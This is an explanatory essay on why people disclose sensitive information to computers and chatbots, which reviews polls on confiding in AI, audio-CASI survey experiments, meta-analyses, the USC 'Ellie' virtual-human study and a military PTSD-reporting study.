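# Why people tell machines what they do not tell people, and what AI systems should do about it

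## What is meant by telling a machine more than a person?

People sometimes tell a computer things about themselves that they keep from other people. Survey researchers have studied this for about fifty years, mostly because they want honest answers about subjects such as drugs and sex, and psychologists have studied it using animated interviewers on a screen. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the practice has also become part of ordinary private life. People type about their marriages, debts and drinking to a chatbot that answers in fluent sentences, and some of them have told nobody else. The companies that build chatbots therefore have to decide whether a chatbot should encourage these users to tell a person, and how it could do so without pushing.

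In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans, for Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), whether they ever tell AI things that they would not tell other people. Those who said yes could describe what they meant, and Elon University published some of their answers. One person wrote only "My addiction issues." Another talks to a chatbot about being depressed and added, "I put on a fake smile so my friends and family don't worry." A third, who has bipolar II disorder, tells a chatbot about thoughts of suicide but hides them from relatives, to avoid worrying them, and from a therapist, who might insist on a hospital stay.

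Suppose the addiction in that three-word answer is to alcohol, and the drinker has told only the chatbot. Telling another party something personal about oneself is called self-disclosure. *Personally speaking*, a 2026 study of conversational assistants, adds that the telling is voluntary, so a system that guesses at the drinking from somebody's shopping lists has not received a disclosure.

Self-disclosure varies in amount and in intimacy, and one can change without the other. In *Getting acquainted*, a study of children talking with a robot, two annotators measured amount by counting each child's distinct statements about themselves. They rated intimacy on a four-step scale that rises with the risk of being thought badly of and the perceived impact of what the child reveals. By number of statements, a drinker who lists every bottle since Monday discloses more than one who says only "I'm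 scared I can't stop", but the second disclosure is more intimate. Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor drew a similar distinction in 1973 between breadth, the range of topics two people cover, and depth. They held that breadth grows first, according to EBSCO's *Self-disclosure*. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026), which draws on the same theory, describes painful emotions such as fear and distress as the deepest layer.

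A disclosure asymmetry is a difference between what the same kind of person tells a machine and what they tell a human about the same matter. It is defined by kinds of people because researchers can seldom ask one person the same question twice. Someone who admitted an hour ago to having nine drinks will remember that answer when asked again. Researchers compare groups instead, and may find that people tell the machine more or less than they tell the human.

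A privileged disclosure is something a user has told an AI system but no human, like the drinker's message. The term does not imply legal privilege, which keeps certain conversations out of court, such as those between client and lawyer.

Social desirability bias is the tendency to under-report what looks bad and over-report what looks good. A patient shows this bias when they tell a doctor they drink "a couple of glasses" but actually drink more. It is an obvious possible explanation for why the patient might give a machine a higher number, since they may feel that a machine won't judge them.

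A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that makes one option more likely to be chosen, without removing any options or attaching a real penalty to them. A chatbot that asks the drinker whether there is a friend they would like to tell, and keeps helping whatever the answer, is nudging. A chatbot that refuses to continue until the drinker has told someone is not nudging, because it penalizes silence. Philosophers disagree about when a nudge becomes manipulation.

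### Three claims in one sentence

"People tell machines more than they tell people" can mean that they report more facts to a machine, that they discuss their feelings with it in more depth, or that they tell it things they never tell any person. Each of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of study.

To test whether people report more facts to a computer than to an interviewer, researchers randomly assign half the sample to each. Both halves answer the same questions, which the computer often plays through headphones, a method known as audio-CASI. Because the assignment is random, the two halves of a large sample should contain about the same share of heavy drinkers. If 12% of one half and 18% of the other admit to heavy drinking (the numbers are invented), and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the interview mode caused it. Finding out which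 figure is closer to the truth requires an outside check, such as a blood test.

That experiment doesn't show whether the drinker's wife knows about his drinking. He may deny it to a stranger who interviews him and still argue about it at home every evening. The experiment also reveals almost nothing about feelings, because a ticked box for "more than five drinks a day" records how much he drinks but not any fear he has about it.

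Emotional depth has to be measured differently. Participants talk or write freely, and someone rates what they said, as the annotators did with the children and the robot. Random assignment helps here too, but a human listener and a chatbot differ in many ways at once. The chatbot answers faster, for instance, and phrases things differently. Researchers can avoid this problem with a belief manipulation, in which every participant talks to the same system, but half are told that a person is operating it and half that it runs by itself. Any difference in what the two halves say must then come from what they believe. This method isolates only the effect of the belief, so even if the two halves turn out alike, a real chatbot might still draw people out by the way it responds. The experiment also doesn't show whether participants have already told someone else, such as a sister, what they disclose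 in the laboratory.

Neither design can establish privileged disclosure, because both end with the session and can't show whether the person ever tells a human. Researchers have to ask, as they already do in studies of secrets in general. Slepian, Chun and Mason (2017) analysed more than 13,000 secrets in *The experience of secrecy*. According to Scientific American, the team asked 1,200 Americans online and 312 picnickers in New York's Central Park about 38 categories of things that people often hide. Columbia News' *Keeping Secrets* notes that these include mental health and drug use or addiction. In most of these studies, respondents were hiding something in about 13 categories on average, and in about five of those they had a secret that they were keeping from everyone. Slepian and Koch (2021) cite an estimate from the same work that 97% of people have at least one secret at any given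 time. People therefore have plenty that they could tell a machine but not a person, and to measure privileged disclosure, researchers would mainly need to add a question about chatbots.

The weakness of such surveys is that they contain no comparison. Perhaps the drinker told the chatbot because typing was easier than talking, or because he lives alone and had nobody to talk to. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the Elon survey, found that 47% of the least sociable respondents tell AI things they would not tell other people, compared with 32% of the most sociable. Some of the overall figure may therefore reflect whether people have company, and very little about machines as listeners. Privileged disclosure can also be common among people who still tell humans more overall. In the same sample, 59% would rather have a conversation with friends or family and 11% with AI.

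### How many people confide in chatbots

YouGov asked Americans about things they withhold from other people twice in 2026, in May for Elon and in late June for its own article, *One in five American adults under 30*. In June, the search company DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products, ran the survey behind *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026). The survey firm Verasight asked something similar in September 2025 for *A third have told an AI something* (2025). For the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked about emotional support, which need not involve a secret.

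| Pollster | What respondents reported | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon University | Ever telling AI things they would not tell other people | 1,000 internet users who use AI for personal, social or entertainment purposes | 39% |
| YouGov | Having confided a problem or secret they had not told anyone else | 1,126 adult citizens | 13% |
| DuckDuckGo | Having shared something with a chatbot but kept it from a doctor, therapist, colleague, parent or close friend | AI users among 1,944 adults | 32% |
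| Verasight | Having told AI, in the past 30 days, something they had not told people close to them | 353 adults | 32% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 5,119 adults | 10% |

Elon's survey also produced a figure that travels without its base. The university's notice of the Washington Post's coverage, *Elon research on Americans' use of AI companions*, has 27% of Americans using chatbots for "personal, emotional or social queries". The 27% are a share of adults who use the internet. The category is also wider than it sounds. Respondents entered it if they had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes, and one of the seven was to amuse or entertain themselves. Two-thirds of the group had used a chatbot for entertainment, and somebody who had asked ChatGPT for jokes and nothing else would count. (Washington Post journalists helped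 to write the questionnaire.)

The 39% in the table comes from inside that group, so it works out at between 10% and 11% of internet-using adults. Even this is an imprecise count of people who tell a machine things they tell no person. In the written answers that Elon University published, one respondent tells AI what food they want to eat and another sings to it. Another vents suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and would do so with no person except a therapist, so a human may well know. Others declined to answer: "Um, if I don't tell other people why would I tell it to you?" The published answers probably lean towards milder secrets, since respondents had to be willing to share them with a pollster.

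DuckDuckGo's wording has a different gap, because its list of confidants omits spouses and partners. A person who told their husband everything but kept something from a colleague would apparently qualify. The company's summary says 43% of parents who use AI have told it something they never shared with another person, but further down, the same page defines the figure by a list: doctor, therapist, close friend, parent or child. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) pointed out the mismatch and judged the list the safer reading. DuckDuckGo also uses the results to promote its own private chatbot, so it benefits from a high number. These problems don't make the 32% wrong, but it measures selective telling, which most people do.

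Verasight presents its 32% as a share of all Americans. That is hard to reconcile with Gottfried and colleagues, who found that only about half of American adults use chatbots. If both figures were right, the 32% would include nearly two-thirds of chatbot users within a single month. Verasight's sample was small, with a margin of error of almost seven points. Its result seems more plausible as a share of people who already use AI.

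Age matters a good deal. Pew Research Center found that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. Young people elsewhere may confide even more. Kim (2026), in the Korean news site iNews24, reported a survey of 1,110 Generation Z job seekers in which 70% had confided worries or private feelings to generative AI. When asked whom they turn to first with a worry, 31% named friends, 26% named AI and 18% named family. However, a job site ran the survey among the age group it serves, and some of the worries people shared may not have been secrets.

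Company logs give a much smaller number because they are used to count conversations rather than people. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified about 4.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude and found that 2.9% were affective, meaning that the user came with an emotional or psychological need. Anthropic did not analyse individual users. Someone who asks for help with spreadsheets forty-nine times and writes once about their drinking has confided in a chatbot, but only one of their fifty conversations counts as affective.

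YouGov's question comes closest to measuring privileged disclosure, because it asks about a problem or secret that the person has told no one else. Thirteen percent of adults said yes, including 23% of those under 30, which is close to the 10% to 11% derived from Elon's survey. DuckDuckGo's figure of 32% of users would be about 16% of adults if half of adults use chatbots. About one in eight American adults has therefore probably made this kind of disclosure, as the drinker did. But the three surveys asked different questions, so their similar results are weaker evidence than they appear. All three also used online panels, whose members have already agreed to share information about themselves with a website and may be more willing than other adults to confide in a chatbot.

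One in eight is modest compared with the findings of the secrecy research. If the average person keeps about five kinds of secret from everyone, people evidently keep most of those secrets from chatbots too. YouGov's question also covers things people *had not told* anyone else when they typed them, and some will have told a person since. One of Elon's respondents describes going to AI first: "Sometimes I run stuff by AI before speaking."

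## Do people admit more to a computer than to an interviewer or on paper?

In surveys about drugs, sex and crime, people generally admit more to a computer than to an interviewer, and slightly more to a computer than on paper. Most of the increase seems to come from removing the interviewer. The experiments date back to 1969 and concern the facts people report. The computers mostly asked fixed questions and stored the answers without comment.

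In *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) reviewed the research on why people misreport and concluded that respondents edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of the interviewer or trouble with third parties, such as a wife who overhears her husband's answers about drinking.

### How audio-CASI works

Audio-CASI addresses both worries. The interviewer asks the less delicate questions aloud, then gives the respondent a computer and headphones. Each question appears on the screen while a recorded voice reads it, and the respondent presses a key to answer. If the drinker answers that he hasn't drunk alcohol this year, the program skips the questions about quantity. He never has to say aloud how much he drinks, and he leaves no completed form for his wife to find.

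People don't need to read well to answer a computer that reads the questions aloud. *Exploring racial/ethnic differences in substance use*, a study of teenagers in the juvenile justice system, notes that many high-risk adolescents struggle with reading and with even simple instructions to skip a question. On paper, they would need someone to read the form to them, and that person would hear their answers.

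The interviewer stays in the room, however, and some interviewers help respondents with the computer. West and Peytcheva (2014), in *Can Interviewer Behaviors During ACASI Affect Data Quality?*, analysed 22,682 interviews from a large American survey on family life. Some of the 108 interviewers helped in fewer than 5% of their interviews, and others in as many as half. Among respondents who had help, 16% reported using marijuana at least twice in the past year, compared with 21% of the rest. A gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and ethnicity. Help was not assigned at random, so the people who needed it may simply have used marijuana less. But audio-CASI is evidently less private in practice than its description suggests. In an earlier study that West and Peytcheva cite, interviewers completed 14% of the computer questionnaires that respondents were supposed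 to fill in alone.

### The same questions on a screen and on paper

The best-known experiment with audio-CASI compared it with paper. In a 1998 paper in Science, Turner, Ku and colleagues used the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males, which had 1,690 respondents aged 15 to 19. They randomly assigned about 80% of them to audio-CASI and the rest to a paper questionnaire with identical questions. Both groups filled in the answers themselves, so the experiment tested the effect of replacing paper with a computer, not the effect of replacing an interviewer.

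Turner and colleagues obtained estimates at least three times as high on the computer as on paper for sex between males, injection drug use and sex with someone who injects drugs. Portner (1998), in *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior*, gives some of the underlying percentages. Among boys who used the computer, 5.5% reported having had sex with another male, compared with 1.5% on paper. That is a difference of 4 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.7. For carrying a gun in the past month, the figures were 12% on the computer and 8% on paper. The difference is also 4 points, but the ratio is only 1.5 because the paper figure was higher.

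A large ratio can therefore rest on very few people. In the paper group, 1.5% of about 340 people is five. If three more had said yes, the ratio would have fallen from 3.7 to about 2.3. The Austin Chronicle's *About AIDS* (1998) reported that boys on the computer were 14 times as likely to report sex with someone who injects drugs, but did not give the number of boys. If the rate on paper were 0.1%, for example, the rate on the computer would be only 1.4%.

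The experiment is still good evidence that using a computer led people to admit more. A higher share of the computer group reported each of several stigmatized behaviours, including crack cocaine use (6%, compared with 3.3% on paper), while the two groups gave very similar answers about less stigmatized ones. Laura Lindberg, one of the researchers, told Portner that respondents may feel others are less likely to read answers stored on a computer than answers on paper.

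If that explanation is right, computers should lose their advantage when other people can see the screen, and in one school experiment they did. Beebe, Harrison and colleagues (1998), in *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, tested 368 students at four Minnesota education centres for teenagers who were doing badly in ordinary schools. The questions covered drugs, sex, crime, self-harm and abuse at home. Students reported most of these things more often on paper than on a computer. Among the computer users, those who sat very close to other students reported the least. In a crowded computer room, students can hide a sheet of paper from their neighbours more easily than an upright screen.

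The difference between homes and schools also appears in a review of studies of teenagers' alcohol and drug use, *Assessment of Factors Affecting the Validity of Self-Reported Health-Risk Behavior Among Adolescents* (Brener, Billy and Grady, 2003). Teenagers reported more use on a computer than on paper in two household studies, but not in two school studies, one of which was the Minnesota experiment. At community health clinics, girls reported more frequent drinking and marijuana use on a computer, while boys reported more on paper.

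### What the pooled experiments show

Meta-analyses combine many experiments of this kind, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 studies published between 1969 and 1994. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) pooled 48 samples with more than 125,000 respondents, but compared computers only with paper. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* covers psychological scales rather than particular acts.

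| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weisband and Kiesler | Computer with interviewer | Personal or sensitive information of many kinds | d = 0.62 |
| Weisband and Kiesler | Computer with paper | Personal or sensitive information of many kinds | d = 0.20 |
| Tourangeau and Yan, as cited by Gnambs and Kaspar | Answering alone with answering an interviewer | Illicit drug use | Ratio of 1.3 |
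| Tourangeau and Yan, as cited by Gnambs and Kaspar | Computer with paper | Attitudes, personality and behaviour | Ratio of 1.08 |
| Gnambs and Kaspar | Computer with paper | Drug use, sex, crime and being a victim of abuse | Ratio of 1.19 |
| *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* | Computer with paper | Personality, psychological symptoms and social desirability | Effect of 0.01 |

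In the first two rows, d is the difference between the two groups' average disclosure divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.62 means that the average person at a computer discloses more than about 73% of the people who face an interviewer. A d of 0.20 means that person discloses more than about 58% of the people who answer on paper. If there were no difference, the figure would be 50%.

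So the drinker who hid his drinking from an interviewer would probably admit more on a computer, but he might have admitted nearly as much on a paper form. The ratio of 1.3 for drug use supports this, because it measures the effect of answering without an interviewer, regardless of the medium.

If 10% of people admit a behaviour on paper, a ratio of 1.19 means that about 12% would admit it on a computer. Gnambs and Kaspar call their measure an odds ratio, but they calculated it by dividing one percentage by the other. The true average could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.11 and 1.28, so the computer's advantage over paper is probably real, though far smaller than the threefold increases that made Turner's study famous. Gnambs and Kaspar describe their effect as considerably larger than the earlier 1.08, but for that comparison they use 1.51, which their statistical model predicts under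 particular conditions. The plain averages, 1.19 and 1.08, are much closer.

The computer's advantage over paper depends on the subject of the question. Gnambs and Kaspar found the largest ratio, 1.29, for sexual behaviour. For being a victim of abuse it was 1.07, too small to distinguish from chance. They also found that the advantage was larger for behaviours that teenagers more often left blank. It was larger for heroin and cocaine than for smoking and alcohol, so the drinker is one of the less promising cases. When people describe their general character or symptoms, the advantage seems to disappear. The effect of 0.01 in the last row is practically zero, and in 1999 Richman and colleagues found only small and mostly insignificant differences on scales of that kind.

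Being alone mattered more than any other feature of the procedure. In American samples, Gnambs and Kaspar's model predicts a ratio of 1.61 when respondents answer alone and 1.18 when they answer in a group, which fits the results from the crowded computer rooms in Minnesota. The recorded voice had no measurable effect. It helps people who read poorly, but the pooled studies may have included too few of them to show a benefit.

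Weisband and Kiesler suspected that the whole effect might be temporary. The average d was 0.63 in studies published by 1982 and much lower in those from 1992 to 1994. They suggested that people had become used to computers, or less in awe of them. Later evidence doesn't show a steady decline. Gnambs and Kaspar compared computers with paper in the United States and estimated a ratio of 1.25 for 1995, 1.08 for 2000 and 1.19 for 2005. They thought the spread of web surveys might explain the rise after 2000.

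Both meta-analyses average studies whose results differ. When Weisband and Kiesler removed six outlying studies, their overall d fell from 0.33 to 0.21. The samples in the later meta-analysis were also young, with a median age of 19. Only two had an average age of 40 or more, so the size of the effect in middle-aged people is mostly a guess.

### Facing an interviewer

Experiments that compare a computer directly with an interviewer show more clearly what people hold back. Tourangeau and Smith's 1996 experiment, *Asking sensitive questions*, interviewed more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois. More of them admitted using illicit drugs when they entered their own answers on a computer, especially with audio-CASI. Nanes and Haim's *Self-Administered Field Surveys on Sensitive Topics* examined people's refusal to answer questions on subjects such as support for the Taliban. Letting respondents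 type their answers into a tablet, instead of telling the survey worker, made them substantially more willing to answer.

In *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment*, 139 women and 259 men recruited for an HIV trial answered the same questions by audio-CASI and face to face at a clinic near Mombasa, Kenya. Among the men, 10.8% told the computer that they had injected drugs, and 2.3% told the interviewer. For rape, the figures were 8.9% and 3.9%. Most participants thought they had answered more honestly on the computer.

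But participants reported anal sex, sex work and sex between men less often to the computer. The trial had recruited people for these behaviours, so someone who had joined as a sex worker had a reason to tell the staff the same thing again, and some people may have claimed to be sex workers just to get in. An interviewer can evidently push answers up as well as down, depending on what the respondent stands to gain. Some of the computer's figures are also odd. Nearly half of the women told it that they had paid for sex, compared with 5.8% face to face, perhaps because some of them were sex workers and thought the question was about receiving money.

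Patients have more at stake than most survey respondents, since a doctor can act on what they say, for instance by insisting on a hospital stay. Weisband and Kiesler found larger effects among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults, though they noted that patients may differ in other ways, such as knowing less about computers.

In the 1970s, the psychiatrist John Greist and David Gustafson, a professor of preventive medicine, programmed a computer at the University of Wisconsin to interview depressed patients and predict suicide attempts. Time's *A computer may know* reported that they had compared its predictions with therapists' in 72 cases, and called the result a tentative success for the computer. That result rested on three patients, too few to show that computers predict better than therapists.

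Levine, Ancil and Roberts, in *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, studied a larger group of 102 patients admitted to hospital after harming themselves. Each patient answered a computer's questions and then saw a psychiatrist, and the computer predicted suicidality better. The researchers found that a patient's personality influenced the psychiatrist's view of the illness, so the psychiatrist may have heard much the same account and judged it less well. The computer's better predictions could come from franker answers or from combining them more consistently, and these clinical comparisons don't separate the two.

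### Is the higher figure the truer one?

Most of this research assumes that when two methods give different figures for something shameful, the higher figure is closer to the truth. Tourangeau and Yan call this the "more is better" assumption. It has some support, because people hide so much when researchers ask in the ordinary way that a new method could raise the figures considerably without exceeding the truth. Gnambs and Kaspar cite surveys in which the share of people who said they smoked was up to 9 percentage points lower than biological tests indicated. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that face-to-face interviews captured only 35% of the abortions performed in the United States.

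A more direct test compares people's answers with records. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked recent university graduates about matters that the university had on file, including bad grades. They randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire. Those on the web concealed less of their poor performance than those who spoke to an interviewer. In most such experiments, researchers can't tell whether more people admit to failing a course on the web because they are more honest there or because more people who had failed chose to complete the web version. With the records, researchers can separate these explanations because they know who had failed.

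Medical tests give similar results for secrets more serious than a failed course. In a 2008 study by Hewett and colleagues, which Gnambs and Kaspar describe, reports of risky sex predicted sexually transmitted infections better when people had answered by audio-CASI than when they had faced an interviewer. The Cook County experiment also offers a hint, because answering on a computer tended to narrow the gap between the numbers of sexual partners men and women reported. Every new heterosexual couple adds one partner to a man's total and one to a woman's, so the two averages in a population should be nearly equal. Answers that bring the averages closer together are probably more accurate, whichever sex was misreporting.

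The evidence that people answer more accurately on a computer than on paper is weaker. Gnambs and Kaspar cite a 2006 study in Thailand by van Griensven and colleagues, who checked reported drug use against biological tests and found computer answers more accurate. But that analysis was descriptive, so it can't rule out chance.

Some of the extra admissions may also be false. Brener and colleagues point out that drinking, drugs and sex can bring teenagers status, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Gnambs and Kaspar cite work by Lelkes and colleagues in which anonymity led people to report more undesirable behaviour, but less accurately. False reports distort the figures most when the behaviour is rare. If one boy in a hundred pressed "yes" as a joke or by mistake, a figure of 40% would hardly change, but 1.5% would become about 2.5%. Errors on this scale could account for only about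 a quarter of the gap that Turner's team found for sex between males.

Reports of alcohol use are especially hard to check. According to Brener and colleagues, a breath test can detect drinking from no more than the past 24 hours, and blood tests work best for very heavy drinking. Researchers have also told teenagers that a saliva sample would reveal their drinking, to see whether they would admit to more. The teenagers didn't, either because they had already been honest or because they didn't believe the claim. If the drinker reports nine drinks a day to a computer and three to an interviewer, the record checks make the nine more believable, but none of them tested that answer.

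Unlike the surveys that Gnambs and Kaspar pooled, which ended in 2010, an AI interviewer can ask the drinker what he means by "a few" and respond to what he says. This restores some of the social contact that audio-CASI was built to remove, although there is still no person listening, so we can't assume that the ratio of 1.19 applies to AI interviewers. Weisband and Kiesler mention an early attempt to restore a little of this contact. In an unpublished experiment by Kiesler and two colleagues, a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people's answers the way an interviewer in the room did.

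## Is it the machine, or the belief that nobody is watching?

When survey researchers replace an interviewer with a computer, a machine asks the questions, and respondents also believe that no person is taking in their answers. In 2014 a team at the University of Southern California separated these two changes. People who believed that no one was listening were less afraid of being judged, whether or not a machine was really in control. Evidence on whether this belief also makes people say more is mixed, and the closest replication found no such effect.

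### The experiment with Ellie

The team used Ellie, a virtual human (an animated character that conducts spoken interviews) that they designed to screen people for depression and other mental health problems. An interview starts with easy questions, such as where the person comes from, moves on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ends with something more cheerful, such as what the person is proudest of. Ellie nods, changes expression and responds to bad news with phrases like "I'm sorry to hear that."

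In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist and randomly assigned each to hear one of two stories about a character named Ellie. Some heard that Ellie was an artificial intelligence that worked out its own replies. Others heard that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and would talk to them through Ellie, like a puppet. Everyone met the same character, so the stories manipulated what people believed about Ellie.

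The researchers varied who was really in control independently of the story. In some sessions the software ran by itself. In others a hidden person decided when Ellie should ask a follow-up question, nod or offer sympathy. So some people who thought they were alone with a program had a human listener, and vice versa. Under both stories, participants were promised anonymity and knew that nobody else would be in the room. The stories differed mainly in whether somebody seemed to be listening at that moment.

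The results come from 145 of the 239 participants, and only 134 of those 145 completed the questionnaire about fear. The researchers dropped 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had found out which story the participant had heard, and nine in which the software failed. They also dropped about 64 people who gave the wrong answer when asked afterwards who had controlled Ellie.

That questionnaire asked, for example, how afraid participants had been that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings. Gratch and colleagues treat it as a measure of fear of self-disclosure, although they adapted it from a scale for fear of negative evaluation. Another questionnaire measured impression management, the effort to look good to others. Participants also rated how easy the system was to use. The table gives the average scores.

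| Measure | Told Ellie was automated | Told a person controlled Ellie | Ellie really automated | Person really in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.5 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| Ease of use, out of 100 | 72.5 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 73.9 |

People who thought Ellie was automated were less afraid and tried less hard to look good. If this belief had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100 for fear and about 5 times in 100 for trying to look good. The paper gives the effect on fear as d = 0.75, but this looks like a mistake, because its test statistic and sample size imply about 0.39. The same calculation reproduces the paper's effect sizes for ease of use. A d of 0.39 means that the average person who thought Ellie was automated was less afraid than about 65% of those who thought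 a person was in control, compared with 77% for a d of 0.75.

Whether a hidden person or the software was actually in control made no detectable difference to fear or impression management. People did find the system easier to use when a hidden person operated it, probably because the software made more mistakes, but those mistakes evidently didn't make people more afraid. By this account, people who believe that nobody is listening will be equally relaxed whether or not they are right.

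But the experiment doesn't show that a listener's skill is unimportant. The hidden operators and the software used the same library of recorded questions and responses, so the operators could outdo the software only in choosing and timing them, while a friend or a therapist can do much more.

### Did people also say more?

Gratch and colleagues relied on questionnaires and acknowledged that they had no objective measure of disclosure. Lucas, Gratch, King and Morency analyzed the interviews themselves in a companion article in Computers in Human Behavior. Abrams (2014) reports in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* that people who believed they were talking only to a computer were more open, even when Ellie asked what they felt guilty about. Video analysis also showed more intense facial expressions of sadness in this group. Abrams gives no figures for either result.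 The Gratch and Lucas papers appear to draw on the same 239 volunteers, so they count as one experiment.

The researchers removed people after assigning them to groups, which may have skewed the comparison. Setting aside the sessions in which the operator knew the story, they excluded nearly three in ten of the remaining participants for giving the wrong answer about who controlled Ellie. Suppose anxious people are especially likely to suspect a hidden watcher. Those told that Ellie was automated would then answer wrongly and be excluded, while those told about the colleague would stay in. The second group would end up more afraid even if the story had no effect. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but the differences between the groups are small enough for it to matter.

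The experiment's human condition was also unusual, because the person listening was a stranger who watched from another room and spoke through a cartoon. The drinker's alternative to a chatbot is probably his wife or a doctor, whose face he can see. One participant called the arrangement "weird" and added, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The experiment is therefore good evidence that an unseen observer makes people uneasy, but it doesn't show whether people would tell Ellie more than they would tell an ordinary interviewer.

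The closest replication is in Hsu's (2020) *Eliciting Information from Adults*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Otago in New Zealand. Hsu asked 111 adults, mostly women in their early twenties, to describe something that had embarrassed them. Adapting the two stories from the Californian experiment, Hsu told some participants that the character was automated and others that a person controlled it. In fact, a hidden person spoke through the character in every session. The two groups said about the same amount, and their accounts were about equally coherent.

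The character's appearance did make a difference. Half the participants saw a cartoon woman who blinked and tilted her head, and half saw only a sound wave, like the one Apple uses for Siri. Participants used an average of 110 words with the sound wave and 82 with the woman. Hsu, Gross and Hayne later published these results in a journal article, *The avatar face-off* (2024).

Hsu's result doesn't refute the Californian one. With 111 people, Hsu had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as Ellie's effect on fear. The two studies also measured different outcomes, and people may feel less afraid without saying any more. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, in which an AI program interviewed 15 students aloud about their use of AI. The students described feeling less social pressure than with a human interviewer, but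 also giving shallower answers. That may be partly because the program asked for an example or more detail in only about 5% of its turns. The subject also wasn't very sensitive, so the students had little to hide.

Two text-based experiments suggest that believing the listener is human can even increase disclosure or closeness. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes one with 22 people. In the other, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert (2026) found that AI created more closeness than humans did only when it was labelled as human.

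### Why a face might matter

If people open up because no one is there to judge them, they should tell a virtual human more than a human interviewer. Pickard and Roster (2020) tested this with 158 people, who answered sensitive questions from a human interviewer, a virtual human or audio-CASI. They disclosed most to audio-CASI, which has no face, and their disclosure to the virtual human and the human interviewer did not differ significantly.

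This fits Hsu's result with the sound wave. A face on the screen may make people feel observed even when they know it belongs to a program. This fits less well with Kiesler's unpublished finding that a small picture of the interviewer did not inhibit people, though a still picture may have less effect than a face that looks back and talks.

The effect of a face may also grow with time. Gratch and colleagues cite a 2013 dissertation by Vardoulakis in which patients repeatedly used either a virtual human or a text-based system. Social desirability bias increased among patients who used the virtual human and decreased among those who used text. Most experiments with virtual humans last a single session, so they would miss such a change.

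### What people would rather tell an avatar

Pickard, Roster and Chen found in 2016 that people were more comfortable disclosing to an automated virtual human (a computer-controlled character on a screen) than to a human interviewer. Lucas and her colleagues cite this finding and suggest that the comfort should matter most for highly sensitive topics and for questions that could lead someone to admit something stigmatized.

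Hsu's participants chose between the two avatars for each of 41 topics. The more embarrassing they found a topic, the more of them chose the faceless avatar. Sixty-nine percent preferred it for alcohol use and 75% for erectile dysfunction, but only 33% preferred it for stress. For depression, they were almost evenly divided.

In an earlier part of the thesis, Hsu offered people a choice between an avatar and a human professional. Most preferred the human overall, but they leaned towards the avatar for sexual subjects and towards a therapist for mental health. The University of Otago (2021) reported a related result, with very little difference between avatar and human for depression and anxiety. The drinker might therefore prefer to report nine drinks a day to something without a face, but still want to talk to a person about being scared. These are stated preferences, however, and few participants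 were likely to have the problems they were asked about.

### Soldiers and the official form

Soldiers have practical reasons to hide symptoms, besides shame. After a deployment, American service members complete an official health form that goes into their military record, and many fear they will lose postings or security clearances if they admit to psychological problems. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) compared this form with an anonymous version and with an interview by a virtual human. The researchers counted how many of three core symptoms of post-traumatic stress each person reported: unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard.

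The first study began with 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan, but technical failures reduced the number to 24. The second study had 132 participants, some serving and some retired, of whom 126 completed both the anonymous form and the interview. The table shows the average number of symptoms, out of three.

| Group | Official form | Anonymous form | Virtual human |
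|---|---|---|---|
| National Guard (24) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Serving and retired personnel (126) | Not used | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Of these, people with milder symptoms (64) | Not used | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Of these, people with more severe symptoms (62) | Not used | 1.95 | 1.92 |

In the National Guard study, the 24 people reported six symptoms between them on the official form, eight on the anonymous one and 19 to the virtual human. The difference between the two forms was too small to distinguish from chance, but both differences from the virtual human were statistically significant. The wording gives a reason for caution. The forms asked whether some horrible experience had left people "constantly on guard, watchful, or easily startled." The virtual human asked about any times recently when they had felt jumpy, and most people can remember one. (Researchers who did not know the other answers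 decided whether each reply counted as a symptom.)

Lucas and colleagues used identical wording in the second study, and the difference shrank from 0.46 symptoms to 0.16. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8 times in 100, so it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The increase came entirely from people with milder symptoms, and the researchers suggest that virtual humans could find cases that questionnaires miss.

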